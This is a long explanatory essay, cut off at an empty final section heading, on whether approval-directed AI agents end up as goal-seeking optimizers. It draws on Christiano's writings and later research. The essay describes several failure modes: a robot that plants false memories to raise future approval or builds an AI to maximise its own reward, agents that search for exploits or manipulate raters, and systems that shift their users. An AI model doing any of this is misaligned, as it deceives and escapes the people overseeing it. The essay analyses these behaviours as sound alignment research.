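# Do approval-directed agents become consequentialist optimizers anyway?

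## What an approval-directed agent is, and the objection to it

An approval-directed agent is a proposed AI system that chooses each action by predicting how highly a human overseer would rate it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put the idea forward in December 2014 as an alternative to machines that pursue goals. The standing objection is that such an agent would end up pursuing goals anyway. People approve of actions mostly because of the results they expect, so a machine that predicts approval well may have to predict and compare outcomes. It would then be hard to say how it differs from a machine with a goal.

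In the simplest case, a goal-directed agent has some measure of how good an outcome is, predicts where each available action would lead, and takes the one whose outcome scores best. Such an agent is a consequentialist optimizer, because it judges actions by their consequences and searches for the best. Behaviour alone does not always show whether a system works this way. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares two tic-tac-toe programs. One works through every continuation of the game to find the best move, and the other looks its move up in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, while the table loses to almost anyone. Shah treats calling a system goal-directed as a prediction about what it will do in circumstances it has not met before.

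Goal-directed machines worry safety researchers because a capable one could do great harm if its goal were only slightly wrong. Instrumental subgoals are things that are useful for almost any long-term goal, such as resources, influence and staying switched on. A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so once it is switched off, so that goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

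### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano set out the alternative in an essay, Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, with two characters. Arthur is the machine and Hugh is the overseer. Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Next to the goal-directed rule it looks like this:

Goal-directed: a = argmax E[U(outcome)]

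Approval-directed: a = argmax E[M(s,a)]

Here "argmax" picks the action that maximizes the quantity after it, and E is the probability-weighted average over whatever the agent is unsure of. U gives a number to an outcome. M, the approval function, is Hugh's rating of an action a in a situation s, given at the time of the action. Both rules maximize something, but a goal-directed Arthur predicts what will happen in the world, while an approval-directed Arthur predicts Hugh's rating, so consequences count only so far as Hugh would foresee them.

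Hugh does not have to rate every action himself. If Arthur contained a good question-answering system, it could ask that system how Hugh would rate each action, on a scale from 0 to 1, after a few hours' thought. Without such a system, Hugh could rate a sample of actions and Arthur could learn to predict the rest. The phrase "at length" matters because Hugh's snap judgement may be poor. A comment titled *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* explains this using the chess program AlphaZero. The program's network proposes a move immediately, and a long search through possible continuations often yields a different one. Hugh's considered rating corresponds to the move chosen after the search, but it still evaluates only the next move, not the whole game.

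It also matters when the human rates a plan. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes discusses a comparison by the researcher Abram Demski. An agent built to maximize the output of a human evaluation can raise its score by manipulating the human. If the agent instead judges its plans by what the human would think of them now, "brainwash the human" scores badly, because the human has not yet been brainwashed and would object. Byrnes points out that no real person could inspect the billions of plans involved, so the agent needs a learned substitute for Hugh, which may judge plans differently than he would.

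Milder failure was one of several benefits Christiano hoped to gain from the change. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur would behave carelessly too, but Hugh would probably notice, and nothing in the arrangement would push Arthur to hide the problem. A goal-directed machine with a misspecified goal has a reason to hide it, because correction would replace that goal. Christiano argues in Arbital's *Act based agents* that even a very rough model of human wishes is enough to predict that people disapprove of being killed or manipulated, and that they would prefer an uncertain machine to ask them.

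He also wanted to commit to less at the start. A machine built with the wrong goal or a faulty way of making decisions might never correct the fault by itself. An approval-directed machine can change its own reasoning, or even its overseer, whenever Hugh would approve of the change, and Hugh can leave a question open until it comes up. But Arthur also inherits Hugh's instability, because whether it stays approval-directed depends on what Hugh approves.

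Approval-direction also limits Arthur's performance. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits how good the decision can be. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when they aren't. Christiano lists ways to raise this limit. The ratings can be those Hugh would give if he thought for far longer than he could in real life. Hugh can also rate smaller decisions, such as which line of play to explore next, and billions of these, each carefully considered, could add up to much stronger play than his own. Byrnes is less hopeful, because an AI working on futuristic nanotechnology will consider ideas that its present supervisor doesn't understand, and a faithful copy of that supervisor cannot rate them.

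These arguments date from 2014 and later and concern a machine that nobody had built. The case for milder failure also assumes that Arthur does not look for errors in Hugh's ratings. A person watching a chess program may have preferences that range from narrow to broad: about the next move, keeping a bishop, winning, their research team's reputation and living a fulfilling life. Approval-direction is meant to stay at the narrow end of that range. But Christiano acknowledged on Arbital that "it's not entirely clear what the key difference is" between its narrow preferences and the goals of an ordinary rational agent.

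### Keeping the overseer ahead

If Hugh's ability caps Arthur's, the obvious remedy is to raise Hugh's. In Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Christiano has Hugh consult Arthur while rating him, so that the overseer improves as the agent does. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this into a training method called amplification. A human splits a question into subquestions, several copies of the current model answer them, and the human combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with a better model. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of computer network security, where the human might ask separately about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. HCH, short for "humans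 consulting HCH", is the idealized limit, in which a person consults a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they could consult the same machine, and so on without end. In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano called it his best precise model of a person's enlightened judgement, and also "a pretty problematic model".

There is little evidence that this keeps an overseer ahead. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, using a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. The model learned almost as quickly as one that saw the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training used tens of millions of solved problems. These results suggest that the training loop works, but, as the paper acknowledges, they don't show whether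 people can split up real problems.

More recent results with real people are discouraging. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks that resemble AI oversight. On questions that an AI model got wrong, groups of three raters were right 36.7% of the time without assistance and 20.6% of the time with a list of AI-suggested answers. With another method, which broke the task into subtasks, accuracy on such questions fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy barely changed, because assisted raters did better on the questions that the AI also got right. The comparison is observational, and neither method is amplification. In the subtask method, the AI divided the task and often filled in the answers. Still, an overseer who misses more of an AI's mistakes when using its help is not becoming more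 capable than the AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

### The objection, step by step

Critics have put the objection in many ways, usually in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. The overseer should rate one action above another if they expect better consequences from it.
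2. An agent that takes the action with the highest rating therefore takes the one from which the overseer expects the best consequences.
3. To predict ratings in unfamiliar situations, the agent has to work out what the overseer would expect each action to lead to, and how much they would care.
4. On hard tasks, the practical way to do this is to search through possible outcomes for ones the overseer would like, and to work back from them to actions.
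5. Training tests the ratings that the agent's actions earn and does not settle what the search inside the agent aims at. It may come to aim at some outcome of the agent's own, and with most such outcomes come instrumental subgoals.

If all five hold, the approval-directed agent brings back the danger it was supposed to remove.

The objection takes its first premise from Christiano's own instruction to Hugh in the essay on Arbital. Hugh could refuse to follow that instruction and mark down every lie, for example, whatever good it might do, and the premise would fail in those cases. But such rules do not cover most of what people want from a capable assistant, and where no rule applies, Hugh has little to go on except what he thinks will happen.

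Christiano also saw that Hugh's ratings would have to do more than put actions in order. In his example Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur puts the chance of a collapse at 1%, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose first that Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to the other. Then suppose that he gives the detour 0.999 in every case, as a slight nuisance and nothing worse. (The 0.999 is an illustrative figure.)

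| How Hugh rates | Action | Bridge will hold (99%) | Bridge will collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, 0 for the other | Drive across | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Take the detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Detour always 0.999 | Drive across | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Take the detour | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Under the simple scheme, Arthur drives, accepting a 1% chance of disaster to save a few minutes. The decision is terrible even though every rating Hugh would have given is correct, because a wasted trip and a plunge into the river both get a rating of 0. Under the other scheme, Arthur takes the detour.

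In general, if the chance of collapse is p and the detour always gets a rating of d, Arthur drives only when p is less than 1 − d. A rating of 0.999 therefore means that the detour is a thousandth as bad as a collapse, and Arthur will tolerate a risk of up to one in a thousand. Decision theorists construct a utility scale in the same way. They give the best outcome 1 and the worst 0, and place anything in between by asking what gamble between the two a person would accept in exchange for it.

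Christiano also suggests that Hugh give a 1 to the action that is best given what Arthur knows. The detour then gets the highest rating. But to tell that the detour is best, Hugh must himself weigh a 1% chance of collapse against the nuisance, so the stakes still affect his rating. They stop mattering only if Arthur can predict exactly what Hugh will say, in which case any scale that rates the right action highest will work.

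This narrows the gap between the two formulas considerably. If Hugh rates actions as the bridge example requires, M(s,a) is roughly the utility that Hugh expects to follow from a, so an agent that maximizes it is maximizing expected utility as Hugh judges it. The two rules can still choose different actions when Arthur foresees something that Hugh would miss even after long thought. Both rules take consequences into account, but they differ in whose forecast they use.

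### Three claims in one

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating separate claims. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice distinguishes two kinds of scepticism. One is that these agents are still maximizing something, namely approval. The other is that goal-seeking processes may arise inside them and eventually take over. It also helps to separate reasoning about outcomes from such a takeover, because an agent might reason about outcomes without any of these processes having taken over.

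The behaviour claim is that an approval-directed agent acts the way an optimizer would if it were pursuing the outcomes its overseer wants. The claim needs only the first two premises and an agent that predicts ratings accurately. Since the agent chooses one action at a time, the size of an action also matters. A harmful ten-step plan goes ahead only if each step would earn a high rating by itself, whereas a plan that counts as a single action needs approval once. Many people on both sides could accept the behaviour claim, and Christiano expected his agents to be about as useful as goal-directed ones in most situations. A reader of *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* asked in what sense doing what someone else likes is not a goal. Shah largely conceded that the word "goal" could apply, but held that an agent pursuing others' goals is still importantly different from one with goals of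 its own.

The cognition claim is that predicting approval well requires the agent to model outcomes and search over them internally. The third and fourth premises support this claim. It would be true if no method that needs less computation, such as remembered cases or rules of thumb, could match Hugh's considered ratings on hard and unfamiliar tasks. Good behaviour on familiar tasks cannot show that, as the tic-tac-toe table illustrates. Testing the claim requires changing the situation and seeing what the agent does, or looking at its internal workings. Christiano called the possibility of an intelligent approval-directed agent with no internal goal-direction "probably the most important follow-up question", and proposed as a first answer that Hugh's approval govern the internal steps too.

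The motive claim is that the agent's internal search comes to serve an outcome of the agent's own, even against the overseer. This is the claim that, if true, would make the agent dangerous. It requires training to produce a search for something other than approval that happens to coincide with approval in the cases training covers. Christiano raised this possibility in 2014, noting that agents selected for winning approval in tests need not seek it elsewhere, just as people don't reliably maximize their number of descendants. He concluded that blind search over possible agents probably could not yield approval-directed ones, but later withdrew that conclusion. Myopic training, which reinforces each action only by its own immediate score, is one later attempt to keep such targets from forming.

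The cognition claim also does not establish the motive claim by itself. In the dialogue *context dependent consequentialism*, one participant describes an agent that chooses experiments with a goal in mind but never considers hacking the server to get its result. One could argue that such an agent won't last, because training will weed it out or because it will change once it reflects on its own choices, but either argument needs support beyond the fact that the agent plans. An agent that serves Hugh and one that serves itself take the same actions as long as Hugh approves of the outcome they are searching for. They act differently when Hugh would say no and the agent could get the outcome anyway.

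## 2014 to 2015: Christiano's first answer and his own counterexample

Christiano's 2014 essay contains an early version of the cognition claim. Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings before it can act on them, and it might predict them in a goal-directed way. Suppose Arthur runs a long calculation because the result will improve its forecast of what Hugh will say. Arthur would then have an internal goal of forecasting accurately, even though it looks approval-directed from the outside.

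### Approval for each internal step

Christiano answered on Arbital that the same rule should apply to Arthur's decisions about what to calculate. Arthur should run the calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to run it highly. Usually this makes no difference, since Hugh also wants good forecasts and would approve of most calculations that improve them. It matters when a calculation would earn Arthur a better rating in a way Hugh would object to.

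Hugh will sometimes rate a bad action highly because he doesn't understand it. If Arthur chooses every internal step for its effect on the final rating, it has a reason to look for such actions, and a capable Arthur might find them. If Hugh's approval also governs the internal steps, Arthur would first have to take the step of looking for actions that Hugh will misjudge. Hugh would rate that step badly, even though its result would have fooled him. Christiano's later post *Concrete approval-directed agents* gives the example of an agent that, to secure the maximum score, searches for zero-day exploits, which are ways into a computer system through flaws its makers don't know about. Hugh can disapprove of the search without knowing where the flaws are.

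Hugh does need to recognize the search for what it is. One reader of the 2014 essay objected that internal approval only moves Hugh's errors down a level, because if he can misjudge an action, he can also misjudge a calculation. One participant in the same discussion replied that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that generates the options he rates, but conceded that a long enough search will turn up something he misjudges even if that process is dumb. Small steps may be easier to judge than large ones, which helps Christiano's case, but a single step inside a neural network may mean nothing to a human rater.

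The answer also assumes that Hugh is coherent, in the sense that steps he would rate highly add up to behaviour he would approve of. Christiano compares this to maximizing some quantity X, where individual steps that maximize X lead to behaviour that maximizes X. Human ratings may not add up this way, since Hugh might approve each of a hundred small cuts to a maintenance budget and be appalled by the total. Christiano noted that an agent built from parts that Hugh oversees is different from an agent whose final actions Hugh oversees, and that the former may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. He counted this as an advantage because it would let Arthur do better than Hugh could, but it also means that Hugh can no longer check a final decision by asking whether it seems good to him.

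Applying the rule at every level could lead to an infinite regress. If Arthur must work out whether Hugh would approve of each internal step before taking it, working that out takes further steps, and each of those needs the same check. At the lowest level, a processor moves a number from one register (a small storage slot) to another, and deciding whether Hugh would approve of that move requires moving other numbers between registers.

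Christiano replies that approval-direction stops well above this level, as does goal-direction. A chess program copies a number because that is its next instruction, not because it believes the copy will help it win. The programmer chose the instruction because it would help. Somebody may also choose a simple heuristic, or training may produce one, because it tends to serve the goal, and the program then follows it without thinking about the goal. Similarly, an approval-directed agent can run on fixed code and heuristics that lead to approved actions, without thinking about Hugh each time it uses them.

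This stops the regress, but Christiano conceded that in many cases, "perhaps a majority", the heuristics of goal-directed and approval-directed agents will coincide. When he programs, for example, he very often decides what a function should do next by asking what he wants the end result to be. An approval-directed programmer would ask the same thing, because Hugh would approve of asking it. So both kinds of agent would do some reasoning from a desired result back to an action, which is a good part of what the cognition claim asserts. In his account, the remaining difference is in how people think about the behaviour of the whole system "and what invariants we try to maintain as we design it". An invariant is a property that the designer preserves through every change, in this case that Hugh approves of the heuristics. This difference is real only as long as someone is able to check whether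 Hugh approves.

Another practical difficulty is that data about what a user approves of is much scarcer than data about cause and effect. Christiano thought this was a typical AI problem and that approval was sometimes easier to learn from. For example, he had recently written a function that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimization. He could instead have labelled some examples with the method he preferred, and trained a model to predict his choice and ask him for more labels when necessary.

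Christiano set out two standards by which an agent might make its internal decisions in *Abstract approval-direction*, about a year after the essay. Let V(a) be how good Hugh would consider the final action a to be, on reflection. An agent could make every internal decision to raise V(a), or each internal decision i could have its own rating function, Vᵢ, which reflects what that decision would lead to, as V does for the final action. Christiano preferred separate ratings wherever feasible. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, traces the error in a network's output back through the network to determine how each internal part should change. He suggested viewing it as a set of simple heuristics for getting from V to the separate Vᵢ. If those heuristics are too crude, the system in effect judges every internal decision by the final action alone.

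He didn't find that alarming either. Such an agent has basically the same internal organization as a goal-directed one, but its internal decisions serve only the choice of one action, and if they lead to a bad action, V gives that action a low score. Real harm would require something irreversible to happen while the agent was still choosing a single action. His one example is rather exotic. Someone might extort the AI's memory-management unit into forgetting a critical fact, by running many copies of that unit in settings where forgetting brings a reward. He took this less seriously than extortion of the whole agent, which didn't worry him much. The argument seems sound for internal decisions whose effects end when the agent acts, but memory is different because what an agent stores now affects what it does much later.

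### Black-box search, and a retraction

A designer needs some access to an agent's internal steps to maintain an invariant about them. In 2014 Christiano considered a method of building AI that doesn't give the designer this access. The designer searches through a huge number of possible agents, treats each as a black box, and keeps those whose behaviour shows signs of intelligence. He thought such a search could eventually find a human-level intelligence but probably couldn't produce an approval-directed agent.

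Christiano worried that agents selected in tests might not seek approval elsewhere, and that data on approval is scarce. He noted that both problems would also affect anyone who used a black-box search to build a machine with one particular goal. His third problem is more serious for approval-direction. The designer has no control over the internal behaviour of the agent the search selects, and should expect the search to have optimized that behaviour for whatever measure of "approval-directedness" it used. The agent would then have an internal goal after all, and Hugh would have had no chance to approve or disapprove of the steps it takes to pursue that goal.

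At the time, Christiano thought a black-box search for a whole agent was unlikely. He expected people to use such searches mostly for components, such as an object-recognition network within a larger navigation system.

In the later note withdrawing this conclusion, he wrote that powerful black-box search could probably produce approval-directed agents after all, as could stochastic gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numerical weights slightly to improve its score. His main priority was now either to handle this setting or to understand exactly what the obstacle was. The note mentions a clear write-up to come by the end of 2016, so he probably wrote it that year or shortly before. In a second note, he wrote that he now believed his approach could target systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, which is how developers build large language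 models today.

The retraction made the proposal relevant to the AI that people later built. But in the retraction Christiano did not explain how Hugh's approval would apply to the internal steps of a network trained end to end by gradient descent, and he had already described a case in which it wouldn't.

### An action function and a memory function

That case is in *Optimization and goals*, a short post that probably dates from 2014 or 2015. *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* lists it two places after the December 2014 essay, on an index page Christiano last edited in February 2016. The post distinguishes two ways of ending up with a goal-directed program. A programmer might put a goal in deliberately because that is the easiest way to get the job done, or might try to write a program without a goal and fail. The second is a strange bug, and most software doesn't have it. With gradient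 descent, though, the programmer writes only the scoring rule and the general form of the program, and training fills in the rest.

The agent in the post controls a robot. At each step t it receives an observation xₜ, which is a 0 or a 1, and takes an action aₜ, which is also a 0 or a 1. It has a memory sₜ, a list of numbers that all start at zero. (This s is the agent's own memory, while the s in M(s,a) is the situation Hugh considers.) Two learned functions do all the work:

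Action function: aₜ = A(sₜ)

Update function: sₜ₊₁ = S(sₜ, xₜ)

A reads the memory and picks an action. S takes the old memory and the new observation and writes the new memory. If both are ordinary neural networks, together they form a recurrent network, which takes its own previous state as input at every step. Christiano asked readers to imagine such a network performing far better than any could at the time.

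To train the agent, the designers let the current version run the robot and record its sensor readings. For each step, they fill in a table, rₜ, with their approval of each of the two possible actions. They then adjust A and S together to maximize the sum of approvals over the recording, Σ rₜ(aₜ). Because each table covers both actions, training can score an action that the robot never took. But the recorded observations are fixed, so training cannot show what the robot would have seen next if it had taken that action.

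The design seems to rule out long-term plans. A is essentially a classifier that labels each memory with the most approved action. Its choice at one step affects only the approval for that step, so training never reinforces it for anything that happens afterwards. Approval-direction requires this short-sighted behaviour.

By contrast, what S writes into memory at step 10 can affect the actions at steps 11, 12 and 500, so training adjusts S according to the approvals at all of those steps. The designers want this because a memory that served only the next action would soon lose everything not immediately relevant. A robot that learned in the morning where its user had left the keys would have forgotten by the time the user asked for them in the evening.

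Christiano then works out how S would behave if training went very well. The memory would hold beliefs about the world, and S would update them as observations came in. With limited space, S would keep the facts most likely to be useful later. It would also store the results of computations, because A has little time to compute anything itself. For instance, if the agent saw a puzzle on a sheet of paper, it might work out the answer over many steps and store it. To decide which of two facts to forget, S might predict the approval that would follow in each case and choose the option with more. It might also skip a fact if it expects to observe it again soon. To make these choices, S has to predict its future observations, its own later updates, and how A will respond to the resulting memory.

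All of this makes the robot perform better, and Christiano calls it "the shadow of plans". A still picks each action greedily, but S reasons about the future to pick memories for their long-term effects.

During training this planning can't do much harm. The recording is fixed, so a different memory changes the agent's scores but not events in the world. In deployment a different memory leads to a different action, which changes what happens next. Christiano expects a good general-purpose learner to learn this, along with the many other patterns that appear only in deployment. For example, a robot that forgets where an item is, and can't find it when asked, will probably get a reminder. An S that already plans around what it will hear again can also plan around the fact that forgetting something makes a reminder more likely.

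S could go further and store memories of things that never happened. Suppose the robot would do better in future if it had a written note of some fact X. The user hasn't asked for a note, so A has no reason to write one. But S can store a false memory that the user did ask. A reads the memory and writes the note, since that is the action a user who had asked for one would most approve of. The robot gets low approval for a few steps, because nobody asked for the note, and then gets more than before because it can use the note to recall X. In Christiano's most extreme version, which he calls facetious, the false memory is that the user asked the robot to build another AI whose goal is to maximize the robot's future reward.

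### The false memory in numbers

As an invented example, suppose a run lasts 50 steps. With an honest memory, the robot earns an approval of 0.6 at every step. With the false memory, it earns 0 for the 3 steps it spends writing the note, then 0.9 for the remaining 47 because the note makes the robot more useful. In a recorded run, the recorded observations don't change, so the note never appears and approval only returns to 0.6 after the 3 bad steps.

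| Setting | Memory | Steps 1 to 3 | Steps 4 to 50 | Total approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a recording | Honest | 0.6 each | 0.6 each | 30 |
| Training on a recording | False | 0 each | 0.6 each | 28.2 |
| Deployment | Honest | 0.6 each | 0.6 each | 30 |
| Deployment | False | 0 each | 0.9 each | 42.3 |

The same false memory loses 1.8 points in training and gains 12.3 in deployment. Over a run of T steps, it is worth having when 0.9 × (T − 3) > 0.6 × T, or T > 9. It would give no advantage to an update function with a horizon of nine steps or fewer.

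A received a memory in which the user asked for a note, and it correctly took the action that Hugh would approve of in that situation. S also did what it was trained to do, which is to raise the sum of approvals. But the agent as a whole is no longer approval-directed, because at each of the first three steps it passed over an action that Hugh would have rated higher.

The note seems harmless, and Hugh seems to have simply rated it badly. If he had foreseen its benefits, he could have rated writing it highly, and the robot would have needed no false memory. This explanation doesn't work for the robot that builds an AI to maximize its own reward. Hugh has every reason to rate that action at zero, and the robot takes it anyway because a few zeros matter little compared with the rewards that follow.

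### What the example depends on

The argument needs an S that can consider whether a false memory might be useful. An S made of rules such as "keep the locations of objects" would never do this, and Christiano says that simple heuristics could accomplish the same things as the planning he describes. He expects the heuristics to converge to rational behaviour as training data increases. The argument depends heavily on that expectation, but he doesn't demonstrate it.

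Training also never rewards the false memory over an honest one, since honesty scores at least as well on every recording. Two different policies would therefore earn the same scores in training: "store what is true and useful" and "store whatever will bring the most approval later". They lead to different behavior only in deployment, when a memory can change events. Christiano's story assumes that S has learned the policy about future approval and applies it to a pattern that no recording contained. A powerful learner might do that, but the set-up does not guarantee it.

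Training could also favour the false memory directly if the designers instead deployed many versions of the robot and kept whichever earned the most approval in total. A version that stored the false memory would beat an honest one by 42.3 to 30. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied a related effect in content recommendation. A recommender influences the data it will later receive, because the content it shows can change users' preferences or drive some users away. Whether a learning algorithm exploits this can depend on details that seem unrelated. The researchers found that introducing meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts how the system learns, could reveal a previously hidden incentive. In their toy environment, strong meta-learners improved their performance by changing the population of users. Both meta-learning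 and Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, sometimes failed the researchers' tests for such incentives, but both passed with a countermeasure applied.

*Optimization and goals* describes how planning could arise in a system that seems to have no room for it, but leaves open how often this would happen in real systems. Christiano thought that a sufficiently weak S would show neither goals nor human-level reasoning, while a sufficiently powerful one would certainly be superhuman and might show goals. Goal-directed behaviour would probably appear somewhere in between, but he couldn't tell whether it would come before or after human-level performance. He was wary of any design that works only while the system is "good enough" without being "too good".

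The example also supports the cognition claim better than it supports the motive claim. S models outcomes and searches over them, but the search still aims at approval. However, it aims at the sum of all future approvals, while Hugh wanted each action to be the best one at the time. The designers chose that long-term target when they decided to train S on the sum, so it wasn't an accident of training. Christiano observed that anyone who really wanted the robot to maximize its total approval should be happy with the result, but would then be back to building a goal-directed machine. A learned optimizer whose internal search aims at something other than approval would be a further step, and the post doesn't argue for it.

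Developers have since built systems that resemble S. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a shift from memory run by hand-written rules and prompts to memory that agents learn to manage through reinforcement learning. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) states the objective in nearly Christiano's terms: a memory write that is slightly worse in the short term may still be preferable if it substantially improves later reasoning. *Memory-R1* (2025), a working example, uses reinforcement learning to teach a language model to manage an external memory and answer questions from it. With only 152 training examples, it achieved the best results at the time on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. Those conversations already exist when the model writes its memories, so what it stores cannot change what a user says next. In that respect the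 set-up matches Christiano's fixed recordings, where he expected no harm. The risk he described would arise when an agent with a memory trained in this way acts in a world that responds to it.

False memories can also spread through an agent without any planning. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied agents that grade their own past work and store it for reuse. The agents gave inflated grades to wrong answers and then relied on those answers as precedents, so mistakes compounded. On a test of turning questions into database queries, an agent with self-graded memories reached 54.0% accuracy, and correcting the inflated grades raised this to 56.9%. Poor grading caused these false memories, so finding false memories in a deployed agent would be weak evidence for Christiano's mechanism, unless the agent also stopped forming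 them when they no longer benefited it.

### Four responses

Christiano considered four responses. One was to give up on intelligent systems without goals and conservatively assume that any capable system has them. Designers would then lose everything that approval-direction was meant to provide, since they would again have to find a goal that is safe for a powerful machine to pursue. He called giving up "probably somewhat premature".

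Another option is to wait and deal with the problem if it appears. Christiano found this tempting but hesitated to accept it, because he wanted to understand AI safety better in advance, and whether goal-directed behaviour is inevitable seemed a natural part of that. He also thought that theory was still undeveloped enough for researchers to make progress without experiments. He wrote that waiting would become more attractive once researchers were going in circles.

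The two remaining responses change how S learns. One is to train S to write a memory that is useful on the next step, with no training signal from later steps. In the invented example, this removes the incentive to write a false memory, because the false memory earns 0 on the next step and the accurate one earns 0.6. But this training gives a robot no direct incentive to remember the keys until evening. Its designers would have to hope that a rule for updating memory that works over one step also works over thousands, which Christiano called "a pretty optimistic assumption".

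Wu, Morris and Levine later tested something close to this in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). A language model predicts text one token, or word fragment, at a time, and at each position it computes internal results that it can read again at later positions. Ordinary training uses errors at later positions to adjust the computation at earlier ones. Wu and colleagues removed that feedback, so training adjusted the computation at each position only to improve the prediction made there. If the model then did much worse, ordinary training must have been teaching it to prepare for later positions even when this made its current prediction somewhat worse, which they call pre-caching. If it did about as well, the computation that helps with the current prediction also happens to help with later ones, which they call the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

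They first built a task that rewards preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers. In the hardest version, the right answer is usually the current number, but occasionally it is a sum of sines computed from the previous ten numbers. A small network struggles to compute ten sines at once but can easily compute one as each number arrives and store it. With ordinary training, the model learned to do this, and its normalized error was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the sum came up. When trained without feedback from later positions, its error was between 0.97 and 1.26, and a model that always answers zero gets 1.26. The ordinary model prepared even when the sum came up only 1% of the time and about nine in ten of the values it stored were never used.

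On ordinary text, by contrast, cutting the feedback only slightly hurt the performance of small models such as GPT-2, so Christiano's optimistic assumption roughly held. But pre-caching increased with scale and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters. This is a problem for keeping S short-sighted, because the loss in performance seems to grow as models become more capable, which is when the protection would matter most. The comparison is limited because Wu and colleagues cut off all later feedback, while Christiano would have kept the next step's. The text their models read was also fixed, so the experiments concern storing useful information and can't show whether a model would store something false in order to change events.

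The last response is to have Hugh rate changes to the memory as well. This applies the 2014 answer to the internal steps that cause the trouble. Storing "the user asked for a note" when the user didn't would be an action like any other, and Hugh would rate it at zero. Later approvals could not make up for that, because the ratings would not be added together. The drawback is that the human engineers have to work out how the system should store its knowledge. Christiano thought this might be a serious problem, though perhaps a manageable one.

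*Concrete approval-directed agents* gives a version of this. Christiano had concluded that gradient descent can't optimize the memory without compromising its format, presumably because the result would be a list of numbers no person could read. So he proposed giving the action-choosing learner, also called A, something like a complete description of the situation. He also proposed adding actions for forgetting part of the history or writing down extra information. The system usually carries out what A proposes. About one time in a hundred, a second learner, B, can challenge the proposal. If B does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from further approval-directed agents. The system then drops the proposal and gets a new one from A. Since it never carries out a proposal that the operator has scored, no score can depend on the action's actual consequences.

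Someone still has to do the long-term thinking, though. To decide whether the robot may forget where the keys are, the operator has to consider whether anyone will ask for them. Under this scheme, the operator and their assistants make that forecast instead of S. This is safer if they can keep up with the agent, but it takes a lot of work when the agent makes many small decisions about what to remember.

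Even if A's memory is readable, its internal processes may be ones Hugh would dislike. Gradient descent and trial and error both adjust the internal weights to improve external behaviour, so such a process survives as long as it produces outputs he likes. In the same post, Christiano listed this as an open problem. He asked whether user feedback could adjust the internal processes themselves, and whether existing training procedures could produce manipulative behaviour or whether it arises only from explicit reasoning about decisions. He also had no theory of how a system made from approval-directed parts would behave as a whole, and wasn't sure that anyone would find a clean one.

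## 2016 to 2018: Whose goals a machine serves when it predicts a goal-seeking person

If a user, Hugh, always works towards some result, and a machine, Arthur, always does what Hugh would tell it to do, then Arthur works towards that result too. Christiano (2016), in *Implicit consequentialism*, accepted that a machine that obeys a consequentialist user is also a consequentialist, but wrote that building one "does not introduce any new goals into the world at all". Hugh already has the goals and does the reasoning that connects them to actions, and Arthur amplifies that reasoning. Nobody specifies a goal for Arthur, which removes the risk of specifying the wrong one.

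On this view, the behaviour claim holds, at least for a machine that predicts its overseer perfectly. Anyone who distrusts Hugh still has reason to worry, because if he wants to ruin a rival, Arthur will help, probably more effectively than a human assistant would. But the usual worry about goal-directed machines is that their goals will differ slightly from what people want, and Arthur has no separate goal that could differ from Hugh's.

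Christiano called this the best case for such designs but added that the machine "may be optimizing internally, and is itself optimized". To work out what Hugh would say, Arthur may run a search of its own. Whoever trains Arthur also searches the possible settings of its network for ones that score well. The overseer, the predictor and the training process can therefore all involve optimization. Christiano also admitted that Hugh reasons imperfectly and may want Arthur to go beyond his abilities, in which case Hugh has no reasoning for Arthur to copy. His replies are aims for research more than answers. He wanted all of the optimization to reflect and amplify Hugh's preferences, and he wanted people and AI systems to form teams that see further than any single system they oversee.

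Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI, commented that he had wanted the phrase "implicit consequentialism" for something else, a process that optimizes for X without any model of X. The process selects for Y, and X improves because X varies and affects Y. Evolution improved eyesight this way, since animals that saw better left more offspring. A human who designs spectacles, by contrast, has an explicit model of how lenses affect sight and searches for a shape that works.

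The distinction matters for training. If raters give higher marks to confident explanations, training will make Arthur sound more confident, even if nothing inside Arthur represents confidence as a way to get higher marks. So a system's steady improvement at winning approval doesn't by itself show that it plans to win approval. But a training process that doesn't plan can still produce a system that does, as evolution produced humans.

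### How rough a model of Hugh can be

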